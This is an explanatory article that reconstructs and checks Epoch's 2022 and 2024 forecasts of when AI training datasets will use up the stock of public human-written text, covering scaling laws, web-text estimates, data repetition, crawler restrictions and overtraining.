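# "Will We Run Out of Data?": Epoch's forecast of when AI training will exhaust human-written text

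## The question and the 2022 forecast

*Will we run out of data?* (2022) forecasts when developers will train a language model on all the usable text that people have made public. Pablo Villalobos, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho wrote it when they were all at Epoch, a research group, now called Epoch AI, that studies trends in AI. They published it in October 2022 and estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality text in about 2024. In June 2024 they rebuilt the forecast and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

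The method was the same both times. The six researchers estimated how much text exists and how fast it accumulates (the data stock), projected the growth of training datasets, and looked for the year when the two curves cross. They called this crossing exhaustion, or full use. Training doesn't destroy text, so a developer past that point can still reuse the old material. It can also improve its models in other ways, but it can't give the next model a larger dataset of the same kind.

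### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. After each batch of predictions, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. The 2022 forecast is in words and the 2024 forecast is in tokens, so their figures must be converted to the same unit to compare them.

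Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore requires about C = 6ND FLOP of compute.

An epoch (lowercase, unlike the organization's name) is one complete pass through the training dataset. Dataset size counts only distinct tokens, so a dataset of one trillion tokens is still that size after two passes. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) noted that most large language models up to then had been trained for a single epoch. With only one epoch, a longer training run needs new text, which is why the supply of text became a question.

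### The Chinchilla scaling law

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. If developers had kept following it, text would have stayed plentiful for a long time, since a thousandfold increase in compute required less than six times the data.

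Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and asked which split of a given compute budget produced the lowest loss (the measure of how badly a model predicts text). One of their three methods was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

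Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little data. These two terms shrink at similar rates, so the most efficient way to use compute is to shrink them together. The optimal number of tokens grew with compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54, depending on the method, compared with 0.27 for Kaplan. Parameters and data should therefore both grow with roughly the square root of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times the data.

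The usual shorthand for the result is 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting that into C = 6ND gives D = √(10C/3). For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, that is 1.4 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as Gopher was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

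Larger models would need far more training data. By their estimates, a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion.

The law has held up reasonably well, though the original evidence for it was thinner than its fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues had only one pair of models to compare at large scale, and all their runs used less than one epoch of data. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), challenged their confidence intervals. The ratio of 20 is also optimal "only for minimizing the training loss at a fixed training budget", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A developer who expects heavy use of a model has reason to make it smaller and train it on more text than the ratio prescribes, which brings full use of the available text closer.

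The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had already argued, in the post "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022), that high-quality training data would soon become the bottleneck for language models. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues cited the post at the start of the background section of *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the summary that Epoch posted that November. They added estimated dates, with error bars, to the argument.

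### Two projections of demand

The first projection extended the historical growth in dataset sizes. In *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022), Villalobos and Ho collected the dataset sizes of 79 notable language systems and found growth of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year since 1990, or a doubling about every 16 months. Growth looked faster after 2014, but they thought the sample was too small to rely on. The largest language dataset they found, for Google's FLAN, held 1.87 trillion words, which the forecast rounds to 2 trillion for its starting point.

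An extrapolation like this carries forward anything unusual about the past, and the six forecasters thought the growth of compute in the preceding decade had been abnormally large. They therefore started their second projection from compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projected that training compute would keep doubling every six months for another 8 to 18 years, most likely towards the short end of that range, and then slow towards doubling about every 20 months. The forecasters converted compute into data with the Chinchilla law, under which dataset size grows with the square root of compute. Compute that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, so datasets would at first double annually. Once compute slowed to doubling every 20 months, datasets would double every 40 months.

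### Five estimates of all text, and one of good text

On the supply side, Villalobos and colleagues distinguished two stocks of text. The larger, labelled low-quality, covers nearly everything, including chat and social media posts. They built five models of this stock and pooled the results.

The broadest model covers recorded speech. It assumes that each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that devices process 0.5% to 50% of them, including phone calls and text messages. The second model multiplies the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words a year each. The third adds up speech on YouTube, tweets and blog posts, and assumes that these make up 5% to 40% of the internet, for a total of 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year. The fourth takes tens of billions of indexed web pages at 500 to 50,000 words each, which comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ words. The last uses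 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that gains an estimated 8 to 44 trillion words a year.

The pooled models gave a range of 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ words. Only the speech model can plausibly reach the top of that range. At its highest settings, eight billion people would leave almost 3 × 10¹⁶ recorded words in a single year, a large part of them in unpublished private conversations, so no developer could probably use a stock as large as the upper end. The thousandfold spread adds only about thirteen years of uncertainty to the forecast, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, each taking about 16 months.

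For the high-quality stock they counted three kinds of material for which some sort of record exists.

- **Books.** Between 10 and 30 million e-books at 100,000 words each, averaged with an estimate from publishing rates, gave 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words. The appendix has the remark "I don't trust this estimate" beside one of the publishing figures.
- **Scientific papers.** Up to 170 million papers at 6,000 words each gave 0.6 to 1 trillion.
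- **Code.** The public repositories on GitHub take up 21 to 65 terabytes, of which perhaps a quarter is actual source code. This gave 0.32 to 4.2 trillion "words", the widest range of the three.

The middle estimates for books, papers and code add up to between 3 and 4 trillion words. "Will We Run Out of Data?" assumed that these sources make up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, because that was their share in the better training datasets of the time. Dividing by the midpoint, 40%, gives roughly 8 to 10 trillion words. The published estimate was a stock of 9 trillion words, with an interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing at 4% a year. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, or about 17 trillion words, which is the top of that interval.

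### The dates

The stocks would be fully used in the following years, when the two demand curves reach them. The years are medians with 90% intervals, written as decimals, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

| Stock | Demand from past growth | Demand from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.55–2025.75] | 2024.1 [2023.2–2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4–2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6–2048.9] |
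| Images | 2046 [2037–2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032.0–2049.8] |

The choice of projection hardly affects the median exhaustion date for high-quality text, but it moves the date for low-quality text by eight years, probably because the compute curve has flattened by the time it reaches the total supply of that text.

The image forecast is weaker than the rest. Image datasets had grown by only about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and the largest held 3 billion images. The stock estimates were based on rough counts of YouTube footage and shared photographs, and on one industry figure. The forecasters had spent less time on images, and in their November summary they advised treating the image stocks as lower bounds.

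The table in the 2022 version is a better source to quote than the prose around it, which is less precise and slightly inconsistent. In the abstract, high-quality text runs out "likely before 2026", low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. The key takeaways give a range of 2023 to 2027 for high-quality text. The conclusion gives 2030–2040 for language data in general, although the table's intervals for low-quality text run from 2028 to almost 2049.

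The high-quality date can be checked by hand. The stock of 9 trillion words is 4.5 times the size of the largest dataset, which has 2 trillion. If the dataset grows 1.7 times a year, it would match the stock in log 4.5 / log 1.7 = 2.83 years, or 34 months after October 2022, which is August 2025. This is within the published interval, which ends in September 2025, but more than a year after the published median. If the stock also grows by 4% a year, the date moves nearly three months later, just past the end of the interval.

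The starting date may explain the difference. FLAN came out in September 2021, and 34 months from then is July 2024, which matches the median of 2024.5. If so, the headline date of 2024 was a year earlier because of the assumption that the largest dataset had been growing on trend since the day it appeared.

The compute projection is easier to reproduce. Epoch's median projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a run of that size needs about 16 trillion tokens, or 13 trillion words. That is more than the stock of 9 trillion words, which is roughly consistent with demand passing the stock during 2024.

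### What the forecasters doubted

Villalobos and colleagues did not claim that AI would stall on these dates. They assumed that trends in data use and production would continue and that no major innovation in data efficiency would arrive, and they called these assumptions "unrealistic". Models might learn more from each word. They cited EfficientZero, a game-playing system that needs very little experience, as a dramatic example from another field, and argued that nobody had tried very hard to use less unlabeled data because it had never been scarce. Developers might also train on synthetic data (text that AI models generate) or find automatic ways to pick good text out of low-quality sources. The scaling laws could also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had replaced Kaplan's only months earlier, which multiplied the projected need for data.

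The forecasters left all of this out of the calculation because they did not think they understood it well enough to model. Instead, they polled members of the Epoch team on the probability that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The geometric mean of the answers was about 20%. The poll was informal, but it is a much better guide to what the forecasters believed in 2022 than the 2024 date.

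Better filtering was the most important item on Epoch's list because it bore directly on how Epoch had defined the high-quality stock. Epoch measured books, papers and code, then estimated the web and everything else in proportion to them, without measuring how much good text the web contains. Such proportions came from training mixes like Chinchilla's, which was 30% books, 4% code and more than half web pages. But such a mix reflects what developers chose to include in 2022, and doesn't limit the amount of web text worth training on. If books, papers and code had been 10% of good text instead of 40%, the same count would have implied 36 trillion words and a date more than two and a half years later.

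Sevilla acknowledged the problem in April 2024, while Stanford's AI Index was still repeating the 2022 dates, in an interview for Quach (2024), *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. The team had originally counted only text from reputable, edited sources, but was now less sure that models needed to train on such text alone. Two months later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in the new *Will we run out of data?* because carefully filtered web pages had proved to train better models than curated collections.

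## How the 2024 version estimates the supply of text

The 2024 version starts from the web instead of from books, papers and code. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text the pages in Google's index hold, discounted the part they thought was too low in quality to train on, and raised the total to account for training on the rest more than once. The resulting figure, which they call the effective stock, is 300 to 400 trillion tokens, about thirty times the 2022 stock of 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens).

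### Counting the indexed web

The raw stock comes from a single equation:

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

N is the number of unique pages in the index, B is the average number of bytes of plain text per page, T is the number of tokens per byte, and g is the yearly growth of the total after the base year y₀. The growth term drops out for 2024. The central values are 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token. These give about 440 trillion tokens.

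The published figure is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a probability distribution, drew from the distributions many times, and took the median of the products. Some of the distributions are lopsided (a token may take 2 to 5 bytes, for example, with a central value of 4), which probably accounts for most of the gap between 440 and 510 trillion.

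The page count is the weakest input. Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for that word, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues did this for 100 words, spaced from common to rare, and took the word frequencies from a filtered web dataset called RefinedWeb. The estimates from individual words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

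Google's programming interface, which the forecasters used, returned hit counts about twice as high as the ordinary search page did for the same words, so using the search page would have halved the estimated stock. That difference doesn't fully explain why Van den Bosch and colleagues had found only tens of billions of pages. But a 2024 article by C. Shepard, which Villalobos and colleagues list in their references, puts Google's index at 400 billion documents. The page count is probably right to within a factor of three or so.

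Growth is even harder to estimate. Measured by the same method, Google's index fluctuated around a stable size for a decade, while the number of internet users grew by about 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. The forecasters offer several explanations. Between 2% and 16% of links die each year, so new pages may only be replacing lost ones. Google may also limit its index to save money, or drop the least useful pages as better ones appear. Or the method may miss the non-Western web, where most new users are. The forecasters estimated growth at 0% to 10% a year.

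A recent crawl is consistent with that range. Common Crawl (2026) reported that its June crawl included 479 million new addresses. A year at that pace would add about 8% to the 75 billion unique addresses in the archive in 2024, although a page that is new to the crawler may be old. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), cited in a Pew Research Center study of AI authorship in web crawls, found that 35% of new web material was AI-written. These findings don't change the forecast much, because even at 10% a year the stock would grow by less than half in four years, while the interval for its size spans a factor of sixteen.

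### A floor, a ceiling and a question of coverage

Villalobos and colleagues checked the figure against two other counts. One is based on Common Crawl, whose 75 billion web addresses hold about 130 trillion tokens [100–260 trillion], assuming the same page length. Common Crawl has already collected this text, so the count is a reasonable lower bound on the supply.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" sets an upper bound on the supply by estimating how much internet users write. It uses statistics from large platforms to estimate that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. It then scales this amount by the number of internet users in every other year and adds up the years, which gives 3,100 trillion tokens [1,900–5,200 trillion] for the whole web, including pages that no search engine can reach. The calculation assumes that the average user has always written as much as in 2024. Because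 the upper bound is 24 times the lower bound, this check supports little more than the estimate's order of magnitude.

Google and Common Crawl may not be representative samples of the web. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, wrote that Common Crawl wants its dataset to represent the open web and is working on neglected languages, but Common Crawl also concedes that it is hard to know how complete the dataset is. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found that lists of domains drawn from Common Crawl's crawls covered only 13% of registered domains in Germany and 31% in Poland. This low coverage affects the estimate less than the percentages suggest, because many registered domains hold little text, and the equation takes the number of pages from Google and uses Common Crawl mainly for the length of an average page.

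Language is a bigger worry, because RefinedWeb is an English dataset. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but other estimates of the English share of the web run from 20% to 59%. The forecasters calculate that if 20% is right, the web is 2.25 times larger than they estimated. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites a count in which Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, and notes that the platforms WeChat and Douyin share no data with outside developers. Chinese speakers clearly write more than 1.3% of the world's text, so the count misses some of their writing, but a forecast of what developers can use should leave out text they can't get.

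### How much of it is worth training on

Many web pages are spam, boilerplate or lists of keywords. Villalobos and colleagues assume, with 95% confidence, that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They base this range on two experiments from 2023. They define one dataset as better than another if models trained on it perform better at a similar dataset size, and they admit that this definition of quality is vague.

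Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, extracted 5 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl. They used simple rules to remove pages with too much repetition or too many symbols, then removed near-copies. Models trained on this text alone outperformed models trained on The Pile, a curated mix of books, papers and web pages. This undermined the 2022 definition of high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues put the loss from filtering at around 30%, while Penedo and colleagues report removing about half of the documents. Both figures can be correct if the discarded documents were short.

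Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tried stricter selection. They scored passages by perplexity, which measures how poorly an existing language model predicts a text, and trained new models on different slices of the ranking. The middle half worked best, with a test score 0.97% better than that of the full dataset. The middle 30% gave a 0.80% improvement. Most of these models had only 124 million parameters, and the largest had 1.5 billion.

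The lower bound of 10% rests on a misreading of this experiment. Villalobos and colleagues write in a footnote that Marion and colleagues first filtered the raw data down to 20% of its size and then discarded half of the remainder. In fact, Marion and colleagues drew a random sample of about 20% of the snapshot to save compute. Their results support keeping 30% to 50% of text that has already passed ordinary filters. If those filters keep 50% to 70%, the overall share is 15% to 35%, which still includes the middle of the published range, about 20%.

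Duplicates are a more serious problem. The range of 10% to 40% applies to deduplicated text, but the published calculation counts unique pages and doesn't remove copies of the same text at different addresses. Penedo and colleagues lost about half of their filtered data when they removed duplicates, and a similar loss here would halve the effective stock. The true correction may be smaller, since a search engine may already drop some copies.

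Another objection is that the right amount of filtering depends on how scarce text is. A developer with far more compute than text might want to restore the mediocre pages that filters remove. Experiments with small models and small samples can't settle this, but some later evidence favours strict filters. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), Fang and colleagues showed in 2025 that repeated training on filtered text can beat training on a superset ten times larger with the same compute.

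### What repetition adds

The other adjustment accounts for developers training on the same text several times. It comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In some runs they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of passes over the text, and in others they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion.

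They summarised the runs in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of extra passes after the first, and R* a fitted constant of about 15. Training for four epochs is then equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text, and more repetition cannot raise that multiple above 16. Villalobos and colleagues derived from this a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, then lowered the upper end to 5 because developers typically train for one to four epochs. Under the formula, a fivefold gain takes about 6 epochs, and a fifteenfold gain takes 42.

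Later experiments showed that an extra pass over the same text can be harmful, whereas under the formula it can at worst be useless. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, saw loss rise again after too many passes, and pointed out that Muennighoff and colleagues had left most such runs out of their fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training text at the expense of general patterns. The simplest version of the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so repetition raises the predicted loss more when a large model is trained on little text. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the optimum under their law was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, compared with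 950 million parameters and 7 epochs under the older formula. They trained both models, and the larger one performed clearly better.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) is the most direct test of the 3–5x range. It compares training runs on repeated text with actual runs on fresh text, without relying on a fitted law. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five epochs. Five epochs were therefore worth one full pass plus four half-value passes, or 3 times the value of a single epoch. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten epochs, which gives about 5.5 times the value. Epoch's range fits these results well, with the lower end suited to compute-optimal training and the upper end to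 heavy overtraining. But the models in this part of the study had at most 361 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the values hold at the scale of the forecast.

Better training methods may push the gain higher:

- Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameter values, to 30 times the usual setting and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that an ordinary recipe, which already included repetition, would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result with unlimited compute.
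- Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.
- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words in the input as an extra exercise, which was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text on top of strong weight decay.
- Min used smaller batches and reshuffled the documents on every pass, among other changes. The best number of epochs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 8 to 32.

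Late passes over the same data add little, so a model that still benefits from its 32nd pass has gained the equivalent of less than 32 times the data. These methods also need a lot of compute or time. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get near its best result. Kim and colleagues did their main tests on 200 million tokens, about 1/500,000 of the usable web. A gain of 3 to 5 times is a fair estimate for how developers train now, but it is probably too low for a developer with spare compute.

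### From 510 trillion to 300 trillion

The middle of the quality range is 20%, and the middle of the repetition range is about 3.9. Both are geometric means, which suit the kind of distribution the forecasters used. The resulting estimate is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens. Only about 100 trillion of these are distinct, and the rest come from counting the same text more than once because models can train on it repeatedly.

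In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI estimates the supply at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In the paper, Villalobos and colleagues give about 400 trillion for 2028, when they project that demand will meet supply. Growth explains part of the difference, since 300 trillion tokens growing at 5% a year become 365 trillion in four years. The rest is within rounding, since Epoch AI describes its figure as an order of magnitude.

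Epoch AI's explanation of how its estimate has changed since 2022 is also approximate. Epoch starts from an old stock of about 10 trillion tokens, then multiplies it by 5 for filtered web text and by 2 to 5 for repetition. That makes 100 to 250 trillion, which is less than the new total. The paper's own inputs imply about 100 trillion tokens of usable web text, ten times the old stock, and then a factor of 3.9 for repetition. Counting the web directly therefore raised the estimate more than Epoch's explanation suggests.

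### Private text, images and video

The stock includes only public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 760 trillion tokens, and messaging apps more than 1,000 trillion. They expect developers to use little of this because training on private messages would violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits, the quality is probably lower than that of web text, and the data is split among competing companies. They estimate that adding all of it would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half.

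The estimates of private text are rough and contain two errors, though neither matters if the text stays private. Epoch converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, which raises the yearly flow of messages from 165 trillion to about 260 trillion tokens. Epoch also calls its email estimate of 625 trillion tokens comparable to the text on closed platforms, but the email figure covers one year, while the platform figure is a stock built up over about a decade.

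Epoch assumes that each photograph is worth about 30 tokens of text. If people take a trillion photographs a year, ten years of photographs come to 300 trillion tokens. This total includes photographs that were never published.

The video figure contains a larger error. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or almost a trillion seconds a year. At the paper's 30 tokens a second, ten years of that make about 280 trillion tokens. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic, to cover other sites, gives about 4,000 trillion. The paper's table has 1,350 trillion, which matches a rate of 10 tokens a second. At 4,000 trillion, video would be eight times the size of the indexed web, and the claim that including it changes little would be hard to defend. But the forecasters call 30 tokens a second an upper bound, because speech contains at most 4 or 5. At 4 tokens a second,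 the total is about 540 trillion, close to the indexed web. The case for ignoring video therefore depends on how much a language model can learn from moving pictures, which the forecasters did not measure.

### Sites that close to crawlers

The 2024 calculation treats every indexed page as available, but many site owners restrict crawling, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains behind three training datasets, using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of all tokens came from domains that fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. For the roughly 4,000 largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.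 Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, one of the three datasets, though most crawlers ignore such terms.

Longpre and colleagues predicted that another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Newer studies can't test this directly because they count sites instead of tokens, but they show the same divide between large sites and the rest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's in August and September 2025. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million ordinary sites in five central European countries and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out of AI training. Website platforms and hosting companies had set many of those opt-outs by default. The true rates are somewhat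 higher because Lawenda's site lists came from Common Crawl, which misses sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, the rate was 4.3%.

These closures are small compared with the uncertainty in the stock. If developers lost a third of all usable text, 300 trillion tokens would become 200 trillion, which is still well inside the interval. Old text also tends to stay available. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports 353,000 robots.txt files that name Common Crawl's crawler, on sites whose pages were already in a dataset built from its archive. The paper says the owners probably objected only after the crawler had copied their pages.

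The losses fall mostly on new text and high-quality text. Longpre and colleagues found that nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites among the largest domains were closed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects the blocks therefore loses more quality than a single percentage for usable text would suggest.

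## How the 2024 version projects demand and reaches 2026-2032

Villalobos and colleagues updated their two demand projections from 2022, one based on past dataset sizes and the other on compute, and merged them into one forecast. Its median date for full use of the stock of human-written text is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

### Extending past growth

The historical projection assumes that datasets keep growing by the same factor every year:

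D_H(y) = D(y₀) × G^(y − y₀)

D_H(y) is the dataset size in year y, D(y₀) is the size in a base year, and G is the yearly growth factor. To estimate G, the forecasters took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 from Epoch's database of notable models, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), which gives a G of 2.4.

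The projection starts from 10 trillion tokens, a round figure for the largest datasets of early 2024. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Databricks had reportedly trained DBRX on 12 trillion. If datasets kept growing as projected, they would pass 1,000 trillion tokens before the end of the decade.

### Converting compute into data

The second projection starts from C(y), the compute of the largest training run in year y:

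D_C(y) = √(20/6 × C(y))

As in 2022, the conversion substitutes the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter into C = 6ND. The forecasters put the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, whose developers had not published dataset sizes, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That corresponds to 13 trillion tokens, close to the historical base. A run with a thousand times the compute, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock projected for 2028.

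C(y) follows Epoch AI's 2022 projection, in which compute doubles every six months at first and then slows. Epoch AI expected the slowdown mainly because spending could not keep rising fast enough. In the scenario it weighted at 75%, the price of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold. Quadrupling compute every year would then require spending on the largest run to more than triple every year, which Epoch AI thought could continue for only about eight more years. Two more optimistic scenarios, weighted at 20% and 5%, allowed 12 and 18 years. The 2024 paper adds physical limits, such as the energy efficiency of chips, the capacity of chip factories and the years it takes to build transmission lines for data centres. There are some signs of slower growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since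 2024, down from a surge in 2023. That figure covers the whole market, though, and a single developer can still use more of its chips for one run.

The published numbers are not quite consistent. Epoch AI's 2022 median for 2030 was 10^28.67 FLOP, which converts to 395 trillion tokens under compute-optimal training, while the historical projection for that year is 1,900 trillion. Yet Villalobos and colleagues write that the two projections match closely until around 2030. Their compute curve probably runs above the 2022 medians, perhaps because they updated its starting point. The 2028 date comes from the combined forecast, and compute-optimal training alone could plausibly reach 400 trillion tokens a year or two later.

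### Combining the projections

The forecasters gave the two projections equal weight:

F_D(y) = ½ × (F_D_H(y) + F_D_C(y))

F is a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the dataset is no larger than a given size. Averaging two such functions is equivalent to choosing one of the projections at random, with equal odds, and drawing a dataset size from it. Unlike averaging the two sizes, this keeps the extremes of both projections, so the range widens where they disagree. Villalobos and colleagues explain that the historical projection is simpler but seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute, and that the mixture represents their uncertainty well. The equal weights are a judgement and aren't based on a test of how well either method had predicted the past.

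### The crossing by hand

Readers can check the median by hand. An increase from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens is a factor of 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 4.2 years, from 2024 to early 2028. The 400 trillion already includes some growth in the stock, which delays the crossing by less than three months.

The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the stock's 90% interval and both ends of the growth rate's 95% interval.

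| Dataset growth a year | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 400 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 OOM | 2027.7 | 2029.9 | 2031.4 |
| 0.38 OOM | 2026.6 | 2028.2 | 2029.3 |
| 0.48 OOM | 2026.1 | 2027.3 | 2028.2 |

Combining the extreme values of both inputs gives dates from early 2026 to mid-2031, close to the published 80% interval. But both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, so the historical projection alone would have an 80% interval of only about 2027 to 2029 or 2030. The later years in the published range must therefore come mainly from the compute projection. At the lower end of Epoch AI's range for training compute in 2030, 10^26.71 FLOP, a compute-optimal run would use only about 40 trillion tokens.

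The 2024 version projects that training datasets will grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error in the stock of text moves the date by 1/0.38, or 2.6 years. This is the forecast's main strength, because the supply estimates are rough. The growth rate deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. At the 2022 version's rate of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, datasets would take seven years to reach the size of the stock, and the median date would be 2031. The higher growth rate is one reason why raising the estimate of the stock about thirtyfold moved the forecast by only four years.

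### Overtraining

Developers can overtrain a model to make it cheaper to run, which means using k times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At equal compute, the dataset grows by a factor of √k and the model shrinks by the same factor. Overtraining by 5x takes 2.2 times as much data, and overtraining by 100x takes ten times as much. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 214 tokens per parameter, overtraining it by about 11x, and overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version by close to 100x.

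How far should a developer go? In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues model a company that chooses the model size N, the dataset size D and the price P of each generated token to maximise

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens that customers buy. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so the first term is the income from customers minus the cost of serving them, and the second is the cost of training. Training and serving share a fixed compute budget, 6ND + 2NI = C₀. Demand follows

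I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

where L is the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or more data can remove.

The exponent r measures how strongly demand responds to quality. The loss of compute-optimal models falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, so demand grows as C^(0.15r). Demand grows as fast as training compute only if r is about 7 or more, so the forecasters tried no lower values. The exponent h measures how sensitive demand is to price. At h = 1, customers' total spending is the same whatever the price, and above 1 it falls when the price rises.

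The model gives three very different policies:

- With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable policy is close to compute-optimal.
- With r = 7 and h = 2, it is about 5x overtraining.
- With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increases with compute and reaches about 100x at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The profit margin explains this. Without the budget limit, the best price would be h/(h − 1) times the cost of generating a token, which is 11 times the cost at h = 1.1 but only twice the cost at h = 2. A company with the higher markup sells relatively few tokens and has little reason to make them cheaper to generate, while one with the lower markup sells many and benefits more from a smaller model.

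This model explains why companies overtrain, but it can't predict by how much. The forecasters chose r and h to illustrate the possibilities and didn't estimate them from sales. The model also assumes a single seller and leaves out the cost of collecting data, which would presumably rise as text became scarce and make overtraining less attractive.

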